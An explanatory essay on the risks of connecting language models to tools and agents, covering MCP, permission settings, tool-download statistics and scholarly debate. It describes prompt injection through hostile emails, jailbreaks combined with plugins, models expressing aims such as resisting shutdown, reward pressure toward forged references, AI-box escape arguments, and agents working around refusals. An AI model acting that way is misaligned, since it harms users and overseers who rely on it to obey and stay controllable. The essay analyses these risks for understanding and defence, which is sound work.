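# The danger of combining a text generator that plans with a system that can act on the internet

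## What is added when a text generator is given tools?

A language model is a program that continues text. Its makers train it on an enormous amount of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that continue a conversation. On its own, a language model only produces text. It can plan a transfer of money between two accounts and write the code to do it, but no money moves until someone carries out the plan or runs the code.

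Since about 2021, companies have been connecting language models to software that can act, such as web browsers, mail accounts, command lines and payment services. A tool is a function of such software that the model can request. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing an action, seeing the result and then choosing the next action. People who study AI risk disagree about whether agents bring a new kind of danger or increase the dangers that text generators already posed. Much of that disagreement depends on what exactly access to tools adds.

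In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first tools for ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". It added that this text may contain useful instructions, but that "another process" is needed to follow them.

Until then the other process was usually a person. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026), a software executive, describes the arrangement from the user's side. The model lists the steps (open the calendar, find the document, send the email) and "you become its hands". Granados considers this wasteful because the person spends time on coordination and checking, and because a model that cannot see what is happening guesses at the missing facts. Both complaints are fair, but checking also means that somebody with a stake in the outcome reads the plan before anything happens. A tool that removes the person's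 work can remove that review too.

### One tool call, step by step

A developer first gives each tool a name, a short description of what it does, and a specification of the inputs it needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. The guide's sample tools include one that fetches the weather, one that looks up a customer's account, and one that issues refunds for lost orders. All are defined in the same format, so a developer who wants refunds to get more scrutiny than weather reports has to build that in elsewhere.

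When the user then asks for something that calls for a tool, the model outputs a structured request instead of a sentence. The request gives the tool's name, such as get_weather, and the inputs, such as Paris. This output is still only text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Software outside the model, often the developer's own program, reads the model's request and carries it out. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and several searches can take place before the developer's program receives a response. A tool that connects to someone's account uses access that a person granted beforehand. For example, a user who links a mail or file account to ChatGPT signs in once and approves a set of permissions. OpenAI's help pages explain that the connection can then do what those permissions allow. The mail service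 treats a message sent through the connection as coming from the user.

Finally, the software adds the result to the conversation as text, such as a temperature, forty emails, or an error. The model reads the longer conversation and continues it with either another tool call or an answer. Anthropic's guide summarizes the procedure as a loop that repeats as long as the model's last output was a tool call. Results and instructions reach the model in the same stream, so a stranger's email can contain words that the model treats as instructions. This attack is called prompt injection.

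Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, write the resulting system as

S = (M, H, E, U)

where M is the model, E the environment it acts on, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. H is the harness, the software around the model that assembles the prompt, keeps the memory, handles the credentials and asks for approvals. The notation is modest, but it makes one thing hard to miss. A developer can leave M exactly as it was and, by changing H and E, turn an adviser into something that can empty a mailbox. Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model can hold broad credentials, while a model that reasons well may have no authority to act at all.

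### The same request, answered and executed

Suppose a user types: "Find subscriptions I don't use and cancel them."

A model without tools responds to a request to cancel unused subscriptions with advice. It suggests going through a few months of bank statements, listing the recurring charges, checking when each service was last used, and cancelling from the provider's account page. It might add a template letter for a gym that makes cancelling difficult. A user who follows this advice still has to spend an evening deciding what to cancel and doing it themselves.

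Now the same model has a tool that searches the user's mail, another that reads bank transactions, and a browser already signed in to the user's accounts. The model requests a year of transactions and picks out eleven recurring charges. It searches the mail for signs of use, finds none for four of them, and opens the first provider's site. It clicks past "Are you sure?", turns down a discount, and moves on to the next provider. A few minutes later it reports four cancellations.

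| What has to be settled | With written advice | With an agent that needs no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Which records to open | The user picks the accounts and the months | Nobody decides; the model requests what its tools can reach |
| Which charges are subscriptions | The user recognises them or looks them up | Nobody decides; the model goes by names and repeating amounts |
| What "don't use" means | The user knows that a daughter watches the film service and that the tax program matters only in April | Nobody decides; the model treats a lack of recent emails as a lack of use |
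| Whether to cancel each one | The user clicks, or thinks better of it | Nobody decides; the original request covers all of them |
| How to treat a surprise, such as a warning that the provider will erase stored photographs | The user reads the warning and can stop | Nobody decides; the model guesses what the user would want |
| Whether it worked | The user sees the confirmation page | Nobody checks, unless the user goes back to look |

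In the version where the model acts, the user decided only to connect the accounts, perhaps months earlier, and to type the sentence. The model decided everything the sentence left vague. Most errors in those decisions are easy to fix, since restarting a film subscription takes a minute, but deleted photographs can't be recovered if no other copy exists.

The agent in this example runs with approvals switched off, but many agents do not. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that the current version of ChatGPT can show an approval card before an action runs, describing the app and the proposed action, and that the user can decline. The user can then decide whether to cancel a subscription, but has less control over what "don't use" means, because the model has already decided that before the card appears. A card that proposes cancelling a storage plan may not mention that the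 evidence was an absence of emails. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, advised users against prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything", which leaves even more for the model to interpret than the subscription request does.

The system can also act without anyone typing a request each time. ChatGPT users can now set up a task that starts whenever a matching email or Slack message arrives. The task pauses if one of its actions needs approval. Otherwise, it runs without any human decision after setup.

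### How the permissions widened

OpenAI deliberately limited what its first well-known web-browsing language model could do. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model could send a query to the Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, quote a passage as a reference, go back and stop. Any other output counted as an invalid action and had no effect.

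WebGPT had no command for filling in forms. Nakano and colleagues wrote that with access to forms, the model "could edit Wikipedia to construct a reliable-looking reference", even if no human had demonstrated this. Training rewarded answers that human raters preferred, and raters judged answers partly by their references, so a model that happened to do this would probably have learned to repeat it. The researchers rated the risk from WebGPT as very low, given how little it could affect, but added that the burden of proving safety should grow with the model's capability.

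The plugins of March 2023 kept some of this caution. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could make only GET requests, so it could fetch pages but not submit forms. The company wrote that this reduced some risks but did not eliminate them. A web address can itself carry information out, for example. OpenAI's code interpreter ran Python programs behind a firewall, with no internet access. Plugins from other companies could take actions for users, and OpenAI advertised uses such as booking flights and ordering food. Instacart, OpenTable, Expedia, Slack and Zapier were among the first to offer them. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and get around safety restrictions.

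At launch, the tool with the widest reach could only read, while tools that could act were usually limited to one company's service. Zapier, which links thousands of other services, was an exception.

Each of those connections took custom work. OpenAI expected open standards to follow, and in November 2024 its competitor Anthropic released the one that was widely adopted, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* complained that every new data source needed its own custom implementation. Under MCP, whoever runs a service writes one small program, an MCP server, and any compatible AI application can request the server's list of tools and call them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of the protocol's software kits had passed 400 million by July 2026, four times the figure at the start of the year,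 and Claude's directory listed more than 950 servers.

The protocol recommends human oversight of tool calls but does not require it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July 2026 text of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them without a person picking one. There "SHOULD" always be a human able to refuse a call, and applications "SHOULD" ask for confirmation. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" marks a requirement, so an application that never asks its user anything can still comply. Servers are required to check their inputs and limit the rate of calls.

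The same text also recommends that applications pass a tool's error messages back to the model, so that it can adjust its inputs and try again. This is sensible engineering, and it makes agents far more useful. It also means that an agent can treat a refusal as another obstacle to work around, where a person following written steps might stop and reconsider. Zhu and Cai conclude that MCP standardises the exchange but does not establish that a tool is safe or that the server behind it is trustworthy.

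MCP still requires somebody to write a server for each service, but a model that controls a browser or a whole desktop doesn't need one. The model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes, so it can use almost any program a person can, including programs whose makers never planned for this. Zhu and Cai describe a trade-off. A structured call names its operation, and the service can check the inputs and record the request, whereas the meaning of a click depends on what was on the screen. Early systems also performed poorly. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on real desktop applications, and OpenAI called this too unreliable for automating an operating system.

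ChatGPT agent, which AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* dates to 17 July 2025, could click buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user had signed in. OpenAI has since replaced it with ChatGPT Work, which Reuters' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, adding to competition for professional AI tools* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* announced that the new product can also use local files and programs on a desktop computer. OpenAI quickly widened the uses of the product's cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's machines. In July, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* limited it to public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. By August, OpenAI had revised the page to suggest tasks that included signing in to a utility account to compare plans.

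In late 2026, an ordinary subscriber can have an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a folder of files, and can set how often it asks for permission. For connected accounts, OpenAI offers up to four levels: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. The account-wide menu omits "allow everything", but individual apps may offer it. The default is to allow low-risk actions, unless another policy overrides it. Actions that may need review include sending a message, deleting a record and making a purchase. The default for websites is stricter. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that it is "Always ask", that OpenAI discourages the "Always allow" option, and that consequential actions have a separate confirmation.

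### Which tools agents actually get

Product settings show the limits on one company's agent, but not what proportion of the tools people connect to agents can change things rather than only read them. The best count so far is in *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford that catalogued 177,436 public MCP tools.

Stein sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. An agent with only reasoning tools can still mislead its user, Stein observes, but it cannot act itself. A separate distinction concerns reach. A narrow-purpose tool opens one constrained environment, such as a single company's service. A general-purpose tool opens an unconstrained one, such as a web browser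 or a command line. Stein's examples fill out the grid:

| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Work through a biomedical question | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Audit any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse click |

To build the catalogue, Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery for MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found 73,338 candidates. Stein used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to remove those that were not real servers, which left 19,388, and then to label the remaining servers' tools. Stein could get monthly download counts for only 3,854 servers, from the two main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages.

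Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The rise was steeper among servers from registered companies, from 21% to 71%. The change is mostly in what developers install, since action tools make up 36% of the tools on offer and perception tools about half. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads over the same period, and 94% of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved action. Software and IT tools make up 67% of the tools on offer, and software and IT servers account for 90% of downloads. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations, although the number of payment tools is growing quickly.

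Stein explains that downloads only approximate use. The registries record installations, but not whether an agent later called the tool. Stein had to assume that installing a server meant using every tool on it once, so a server with twenty tools counts twenty times as much as a server with one. The data also leave out remote servers and connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot. The numbers may mostly show what developers are trying out. The early percentages also rest on little data, with around 80,000 monthly downloads in January 2025 compared with 14 million by February 2026.

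The labels vary in quality too. Human experts agreed with the model's sorting into perception, reasoning and action a respectable 81% of the time. They agreed with its sorting into narrow and general 72% of the time, and that agreement was only fair after correcting for chance. The 94% figure depends on this weaker label, so it is better read as "nearly all". The rise from 27% to 65% is too large for labelling noise to explain, though the mix of servers with download data could still distort it.

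Even on that looser reading, the arrangement of 2023 no longer holds. At that time, OpenAI's general tool, the browser, could only read, and actions were left mainly to single-purpose plugins. By early 2026, nearly all the general tools that developers installed could act, while 95% of the perception tools they downloaded were narrow. This makes it harder for people to know what they are permitting. Someone who approves a cryptocurrency transfer tool knows roughly what may happen, but someone who approves a browser allows it to download the file they need and also, in Stein's example, malware.

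## Is acting a new category of risk, or the old risks made larger?

Someone who lets an agent use a browser takes on a risk that is hard to describe in advance. That alone doesn't make it a new kind of risk, and people who call it one can mean at least four different things:

- Agents cause harms that did not exist before, in the way that nobody could steal a password before there were passwords.
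- The model and the tool together can cause harm that neither could cause alone. A mail program does not compose a fraud, and a text generator does not send one.
- Agents give attackers a new way in. A stranger who writes an email can try to get the use of every account that the agent reading it can reach.
- The person who used to stand between the plan and the deed is gone.

Any one of these could be true while the others are false. They also have different remedies. A new way into the system is a problem for security engineers, while a person who is no longer in the process has to be put back or replaced by something that does the same work. Much of the writing on the subject shifts between these meanings.

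### Mostly familiar harms

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how giving agents more control affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. All four researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper sorts the effects into three patterns. Some risks are inherent, because they come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy. In other cases, autonomy brings both benefits and risks. Some risks are amplified, because autonomy magnifies an existing weakness.

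None of the three patterns describes a harm that begins with autonomy. Inaccuracy, for example, starts in the model, which may state something false. When the model has tools, the same weakness can lead it to pick the wrong one, and the errors build on each other over several steps. Privacy, safety and security risks all count as amplified. So the paper that draws the strongest conclusion against agents mostly supports the view that old risks get larger. Its conclusion can still hold, since a familiar risk can grow until it is a good reason not to build something.

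Mitchell and colleagues do mark one threshold. Their scale of autonomy has five levels:

1. The model's output has no influence on what the program does next.
2. The model chooses which of two paths the program takes.
3. The model chooses a function and its inputs.
4. The model decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
5. The model writes new code and runs it.

Up to the fourth level, developers control the code the model can use and can, for example, block communication with outsiders. A model at the fifth level can write a function that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop before the fifth level and build semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

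The paper is inconsistent about where full autonomy begins. Its introduction defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", while its table of levels mentions only creating and running code. OpenAI's first code interpreter meets the table's definition but not the introduction's, because it ran behind a firewall. The introduction's definition is better, since the danger depends on what the code can reach. By either definition the warning came late, because Stein's count shows that general-purpose tools were already popular.

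*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to identifying a new harm. Chan and colleagues worry that institutions could hand important functions, such as setting tax policy, to AI systems one at a time. Each transfer may seem too small to oppose. Eventually people may be unable to follow the decisions or take back control, and a government cannot justify a decision to its citizens if nobody knows why the system made it. Earlier machines could not take over institutional functions in this way. But the scenario requires people to trust AI systems with far more than an email account, and the paper stresses that it would result from human choices and is not inevitable.

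They also expect agents to cause slow harms that spread through a whole society and can't be seen in any single decision. Their example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The algorithm predates language-model agents, so it is evidence that automated decisions can do this kind of damage without such agents.

### What the parts can do together

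Within weeks of OpenAI's plugin launch, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety objected in *AI Safety Newsletter #1* (2023) that plugins could let a jailbroken model carry out some of what it had previously only described. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model past its safety training, and users already knew many of them. GPT-4 could already provide information about making bioweapons and bombs and about buying ransomware, but as long as it only wrote text, somebody had to act on the answer.

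The newsletter added that other models could use the same plugin infrastructure, including models with less safety training, such as GPT-4chan, a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. Refusals by OpenAI's models do not protect people from a different model that calls the same services.

The logic holds, and the forged Wikipedia reference that worried WebGPT's researchers illustrates it more clearly than bioweapons do. Forging one takes both a reason, which a form-filling program wouldn't have, and a means, which a text generator wouldn't have. Nakano and colleagues wanted their rising burden of proof to apply even during training, when most people would assume that a model is still safely in the laboratory. If a model has live web access during training, some of the things it tries affect other people. They suggested tripwire tests, traps that reveal early whether a model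 exploits its access.

Chan and colleagues also discuss a 2022 experiment by Perez and others, which found that more reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system through rewards, could make language models more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth and persuading the operator not to shut them off. Chan and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. That caution is correct, but the difference depends partly on the tools a model has. A model that can only write has no way to pursue a goal except through its reader. Once it has a command line, experiments can test whether it acts on the goals it expresses.

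The usual reply is that all of this was possible before plugins. *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (Mowshowitz, 2023) makes this point in an otherwise scathing post about the launch. Developers already had access to GPT-4 through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, so they could call it in a loop from any Python program. If GPT-4 was dangerous when connected to everything, Mowshowitz wrote, the danger had already arrived. OpenAI noted at the launch that many developers were experimenting with such connections.

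Mowshowitz identified four ways plugins could still add risk. They made the results easier for non-programmers to use, and encouraged those people to trust them. They made new connections easier and more rewarding to build. They could get everyone into bad habits. And OpenAI could train the model to use plugins well, which a developer who only describes a tool in a prompt cannot do.

Mowshowitz at first assumed that OpenAI only gave the model instructions for using plugins. Stephen Wolfram, whose company built one of the first plugins, explained in an article that OpenAI had taught the model when to call the plugin. Mowshowitz concluded that plugins were substantially stronger than anything users could improvise, but probably still not a fundamental change in what was possible.

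The API argument is right about the date. If combining a model with tools creates a new category of risk, that category began when programmers first connected a language model to a live system, which was before March 2023. The date is little evidence of whether the combination is dangerous, but it suggests that a product launch mainly changes how many people are exposed. Three of the four additions on Mowshowitz's list are changes in exposure.

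Few people used ChatGPT plugins at first. In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Willison reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins did not yet have "product market fit", meaning that not enough people wanted them. Willison, a programmer, used ChatGPT's browsing and code tools every day but had found no plugin from another company worth keeping. Widespread use came later and through other connections, as the growth of MCP downloads in Stein's count shows. People who warned in 2023 that everyone would connect everything were right about the trend but about two years early.

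### A way in for strangers

A chatbot without tools can also read hostile text, for example when a user pastes in a web page. The attacker can then give one reader a misleading answer, which the reader may not believe. If the chatbot has tools, the attacker can try to use the reader's accounts. Mitchell and colleagues describe how such a hijacking could spread. The attacker would get an agent to send out confidential information, use that information to damage the victim's reputation or finances, and find the next targets in it.

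Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, wrote in March that agents blur the line between data and code, and between a trusted co-worker and an insider threat. Both problems are older than agents. Programmers have dealt for decades with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. The standard defense is to send commands and data separately, so the database never runs what is typed into the field. A language model has no such separation, so this defense does not carry over directly.

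Con artists have always written letters to employees with access to the accounts, but they could not test a letter on a thousand copies of the same employee before sending it. An attacker can do roughly that with a widely sold agent.

Of the four meanings, this one best fits the label "new category." The attack works because one system both reads whatever arrives and acts with its owner's permissions. If the system lacked either ability, the stranger would have much less to gain.

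### The missing person

Chan and colleagues avoid drawing a line between agents and other programs. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it behaves as if designed to achieve one measurable objective.
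- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Systems can be more or less agentic, as the example of a literature review shows. Someone who uses a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the summary. A more agentic system receives only the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer chooses which papers matter and may have no way to do so.

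Directness of impact concerns whether a person stands between a system's plan and its action. History supports the sceptics here, because if removing that person creates a new category of risk, the category is much older than language models. Factory robots work without anyone approving each movement. Trading programs buy and sell faster than a person could read the orders, and computer worms have spread between machines since the 1980s without anyone directing them. Chan and colleagues note that Google has let machine-learning systems control cooling in its data centres.

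Chan and colleagues have an answer in the case of the robots. A factory robot is highly autonomous, but it stays inside the factory and affects only the product it is making, so they do not count it as an agent. Extending the comparison to the other machines gives this:

| System | Does a person stand between output and effect? | Who works out the steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | No | Engineers, in advance |
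| Computer worm | No | Its author, in advance |
| Trading program | No | Mostly its programmers, for one kind of market |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes | The model |
| Agent | No | The model |

Older machines didn't need a person to check each action, partly because people had fixed the steps beforehand and could test them. A chatbot could improvise because somebody read its answer before anything happened. An agent has neither safeguard unless its developer adds one. A faulty trading program may lose a fortune in minutes, but it won't take a kind of action it wasn't programmed to take, such as writing to customers about the loss.

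Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm from 1980 that shows how valuable human review can be. American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people compared the warning systems and found that they disagreed. No language model was involved, so the case supports keeping a person in charge of any system with such consequences. The check worked because the officers had a second source of information, whereas a user who looks at an approval card usually has only what the agent put on it.

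A calculation with invented numbers gives some feeling for how much the missing person matters. Suppose a harmful plan has to pass through n human steps, and the person at each step has a chance p of stopping it. If the chances are independent, the share of harmful plans that gets through is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a person has a 20% chance of stopping a harmful plan at each of three steps, about 51% of such plans get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). If the person approves once at the start and the agent does the rest, 80% get through, so the harm rises by a little more than half. Based on this calculation alone, acting makes an old risk larger and doesn't create a new category.

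The sum leaves out the number of plans people attempt. Suppose people would have carried out 100 harmful plans by hand, of which 51 get through. If an agent makes the work so easy that people start 1,000 such plans, 800 get through. The lost checks multiply the harm by about 1.6, and the extra volume multiplies it by another ten. Speed has a similar effect, because a person who notices a mistake after the first wrong email can prevent the next 99 only if the agent has not already sent them.

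The argument about the missing person also assumes that this person would want to stop a harmful plan. A criminal following written instructions won't deliberately stop the plan, so p is close to zero at every step, and the agent saves the criminal labour, skill and time. The argument is therefore stronger for accidents and hijackings, where a person would be a real check, than for crime.

Reviewers' attention also matters. Three separate reviewers catch more harmful plans than one user who made up their mind at the first step. If people get bored and stop only 5% of harmful plans at each of three steps, about 86% get through (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), which is more than would get past one careful review at the start.

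The model may also check plans itself. To get from 80% back down to 51%, it would have to stop 36% of the harmful plans that the user had approved. It may be able to do that for crude requests. This is less likely when the harm comes from the model's misunderstanding, since it would be checking the plan against the same mistaken idea of what the user wants.

### Ordinary controls and ordinary liability

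Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think it is a mistake to look for a new category of risk. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society can handle AI as it has handled other powerful general-purpose technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but not that power must increase with them, because people decide what an AI system is allowed to access. By this definition, a model gains power when people give it tools. Narayanan and Kapoor thus see the danger in the same place as the Center for AI Safety did in 2023, but disagree with it about how hard that danger is to manage.

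Requiring a person to approve every action is, in their view, an extreme form of oversight with a limited role. The reviewer either starts approving actions without scrutiny or loses out to a competitor who skips the review. They prefer methods already tried in other fields. Under the security principle of least privilege, a system gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when some measure crosses a safety limit. Monitoring brings in a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and designers can make changes reversible. An agent that cancels subscriptions could have access to card statements but not to stored photographs, and its cancellations could take effect after a week.

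*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5, restates the case that AI can be kept under control without first solving alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what people intend. The guide argues that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough, and that many of the limits on AI should lie outside the system, where the AI cannot remove them by improving itself.

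These controls exist and many of them work, but it is less clear whether people will use them. A growing share of developers and subscribers choose a browser signed in to everything, which is close to the opposite of least privilege. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market to correct this, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth deploying. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo has been the most cautious company and is now the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025.

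But the example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A robotaxi company needs permission to operate, and its crashes get wide news coverage. Nobody licenses an email agent, and its errors may harm people who never chose to use it. Agents in 2026 look less like Waymo than like American meatpacking, mining and steamboats, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite as industries where competition on safety went badly until regulators stepped in. They explain that safety gets worse when companies can leave others to bear the harm and buyers cannot judge the product.

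Their most recent work on agents fits their general position but treats acting as a distinct concern. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, they helped write a paper on evaluating agents, which proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged. A chatbot that answers nine questions in ten correctly is useful to a reader who can check its answers, but an agent that deletes the right files nine times in ten is not useful, particularly if nobody can predict when it will fail.

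The same paper would presumably assign blame in the ordinary way, and existing law provides some basis for doing so. Chan and colleagues point out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, so calling a system an agent doesn't excuse anyone from responsibility. The law firm Baker Botts, in *When AI Agents Misbehave*, recommends an article by the law professor Noam Kolt, who applies the traditional law of agency to AI.

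Insurers are less comfortable. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article in an actuaries' magazine, calls agents a "novel exposure". In the case Li discusses, there was little record of what the agent did, and the same input could lead to different behaviour. Insurers usually set prices using past losses and their causes, and there is little information about either for agents so far. The policy paper *Governing AI Agents* takes a middle position, predicting that existing regulation will cover many of the risks but listing as unresolved who is liable, how people can still intervene, and what an agent should be allowed to access. Least privilege depends on an answer to the last question. The principles of ordinary liability still work well enough for agents, but the institutions that would apply them are not ready.

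### Can advice stay advice?

The argument so far assumes that developers could limit a model to producing text if they wanted to. Some writers on AI risk have long doubted that this limit could last, or that it would help much if it did.

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished an "agent AI", which works out the best action and carries it out, from a "tool AI", which works out the best action and displays it for a person to judge. (A "tool" here is a whole AI system, not a function that a model calls.) Google Maps is a simple tool AI, because it shows a route and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought that much more advanced systems could also be built as tools, and that this would make them far safer. Yoshua Bengio has since revived this hope with his proposal for non-agentic AI.

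The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people would turn such tools into agents because agents are worth more. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person at each step, and it can learn from the results of its own actions. Chan and colleagues see similar incentives. A more agentic system needs less paid human attention and may find solutions that nobody would have specified. Their example is the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 partly through a move that had looked like a mistake. They also cite military competition, scientific prestige and the absence of regulation, and note that some agency may emerge without anyone planning it as models improve.

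Events have mostly supported Gwern's view. About a week after OpenAI announced plugins, Anthropic gave its model access to more than 5,000 apps through Zapier, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The Center thought OpenAI's decision had probably put pressure on Anthropic. It also noted that an OpenAI cofounder had once said the company would treat POST requests, which submit data to a website, with much more caution than requests that only fetch a page.

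A month later the physicist Max Tegmark drew up a list of things that, by the conventional wisdom of earlier years, nobody should do with powerful AI. The list appears in Tegmark (2023), *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*:

- Don't teach it to code, because this makes it easier for the AI to improve itself.
- Don't connect it to the internet, where it could learn how to manipulate people or gain power.
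- Don't give it a public API, because criminals could build it into their own programs.
- Don't start an arms race, because everyone will then put speed before safety.

Tegmark wrote that the industry had broken all four rules. The list summarizes the rules without arguing for them, and it concerns systems that might surpass people and escape their control, which GPT-4 could not. Only the rule about the internet deals directly with what a model can reach. The rule about APIs is consistent with Mowshowitz's view that the important connection came before plugins. Still, the list is good evidence that people in the field had once expected some kind of isolation.

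People usually called that isolation a box. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recount the debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Around 2010, sceptics told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give a dangerous AI much freedom, and that its makers would lock it up and let it speak only to trained gatekeepers. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that an AI buried in concrete would be safe but useless. Its makers want it to cure diseases and invent technology, they argued, and any channel that lets it help could also let it do harm.

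In one thought experiment, a superintelligent AI may talk to only one person, Alice. To build inventions that no human could have designed, Alice must carry out many steps she does not understand, which lets the AI act in the physical world through her.

This is the strongest form of the claim that text already acts, and it depends heavily on how well Alice understands her instructions. Someone cancelling a film subscription from a written list understands every step and can catch a mistake, but someone mixing chemicals from a recipe beyond their training cannot. In the earlier calculation, p falls towards zero as the plan gets harder to follow, so having Alice carry out three steps stops little more than having her carry out none. The human check is therefore least useful for the advanced work that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

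Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a sufficiently intelligent AI could talk its way past a suspicious gatekeeper. Yudkowsky once bet someone $20 that he could do this himself, playing the AI in a private chat, and won. But Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They object that subjects in the persuasion tests they have seen had little or nothing to lose, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's bet. Alice, however, only needs to trust advice she cannot check, as patients do every day, rather than be persuaded to act against her interests.

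Even a trusting Alice slows a model down. A model that works through people needs someone willing to do each job, can only move at human speed, and runs the risk that any of them may mention the work to a colleague. Agents remove these limits. The Alice argument therefore weakens the case for treating acting as a new category of risk for the most advanced plans, but not for the rest.

The argument against boxing AI may itself have done some harm. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post observed that safety researchers had spent years explaining why boxing would fail, and were then dismayed when companies didn't bother with it. Another had suggested keeping advanced AI in a sandbox and selling only the games and art it produced. People worried about AI replied that this would at best delay the danger a little, because the most capable systems would break out anyway. Even a short delay might have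 been worthwhile with the systems of 2023, which were nowhere near able to break out.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the pressure towards agents too, describing an "ever-present temptation" to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, but they predict that the resulting errors will hold companies back. OpenAI's browser partly supports both predictions, since it can do far more than in 2023 but still asks by default before using a website.

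## What can a wrongdoer do with an agent that written instructions did not allow?

Removing human review matters less for crime than for accidents, because criminals would not have stopped their own plans. The extra help an agent gives them depends on what their crimes require.

Besides an idea, most crimes require the skill to carry out each step and respond when one fails, time to do the work, access to the accounts, goods or buildings involved, and money for equipment and services before the crime has earned anything. Many also require other people, whom the criminal has to find, pay and trust.

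| What a crime needs | From a tutorial | From working code | From an agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | An explanation that the reader must understand and adapt | A finished solution to one problem | Adjustments when a step fails, even if the criminal doesn't understand why it failed |
| Time | Less research | Less repetition | Hours of work while the criminal does something else |
| Access | None | None until someone runs it | Use of any account or password that the criminal supplies or the agent finds |
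| Money | None | Savings on programmers | Savings on staff, and the ability to spend funds it controls |
| Willing people | None | None | A substitute for some accomplices, and a way to hire or deceive others |

A patient criminal can get some of what the last column lists from a chatbot, by pasting in each error message and typing out the reply. This slowly supplies much of the skill, but only an agent does the work itself and uses the access. An agent can also replace accomplices, who might refuse, demand a larger share or go to the police. Stein adds that tools for some kinds of work lower the cost of crime, so a jump in their downloads could give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

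### The chemistry test of 2023

GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks released with it in March 2023, describes how one of OpenAI's testers gave GPT-4 a literature search, a chemical lookup, a web search, a synthesis planner and a way to check what suppliers sold. The tester started with a leukaemia drug, a harmless choice, and GPT-4 used the tools in sequence to find similar compounds that were for sale. OpenAI warned that the same procedure could find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

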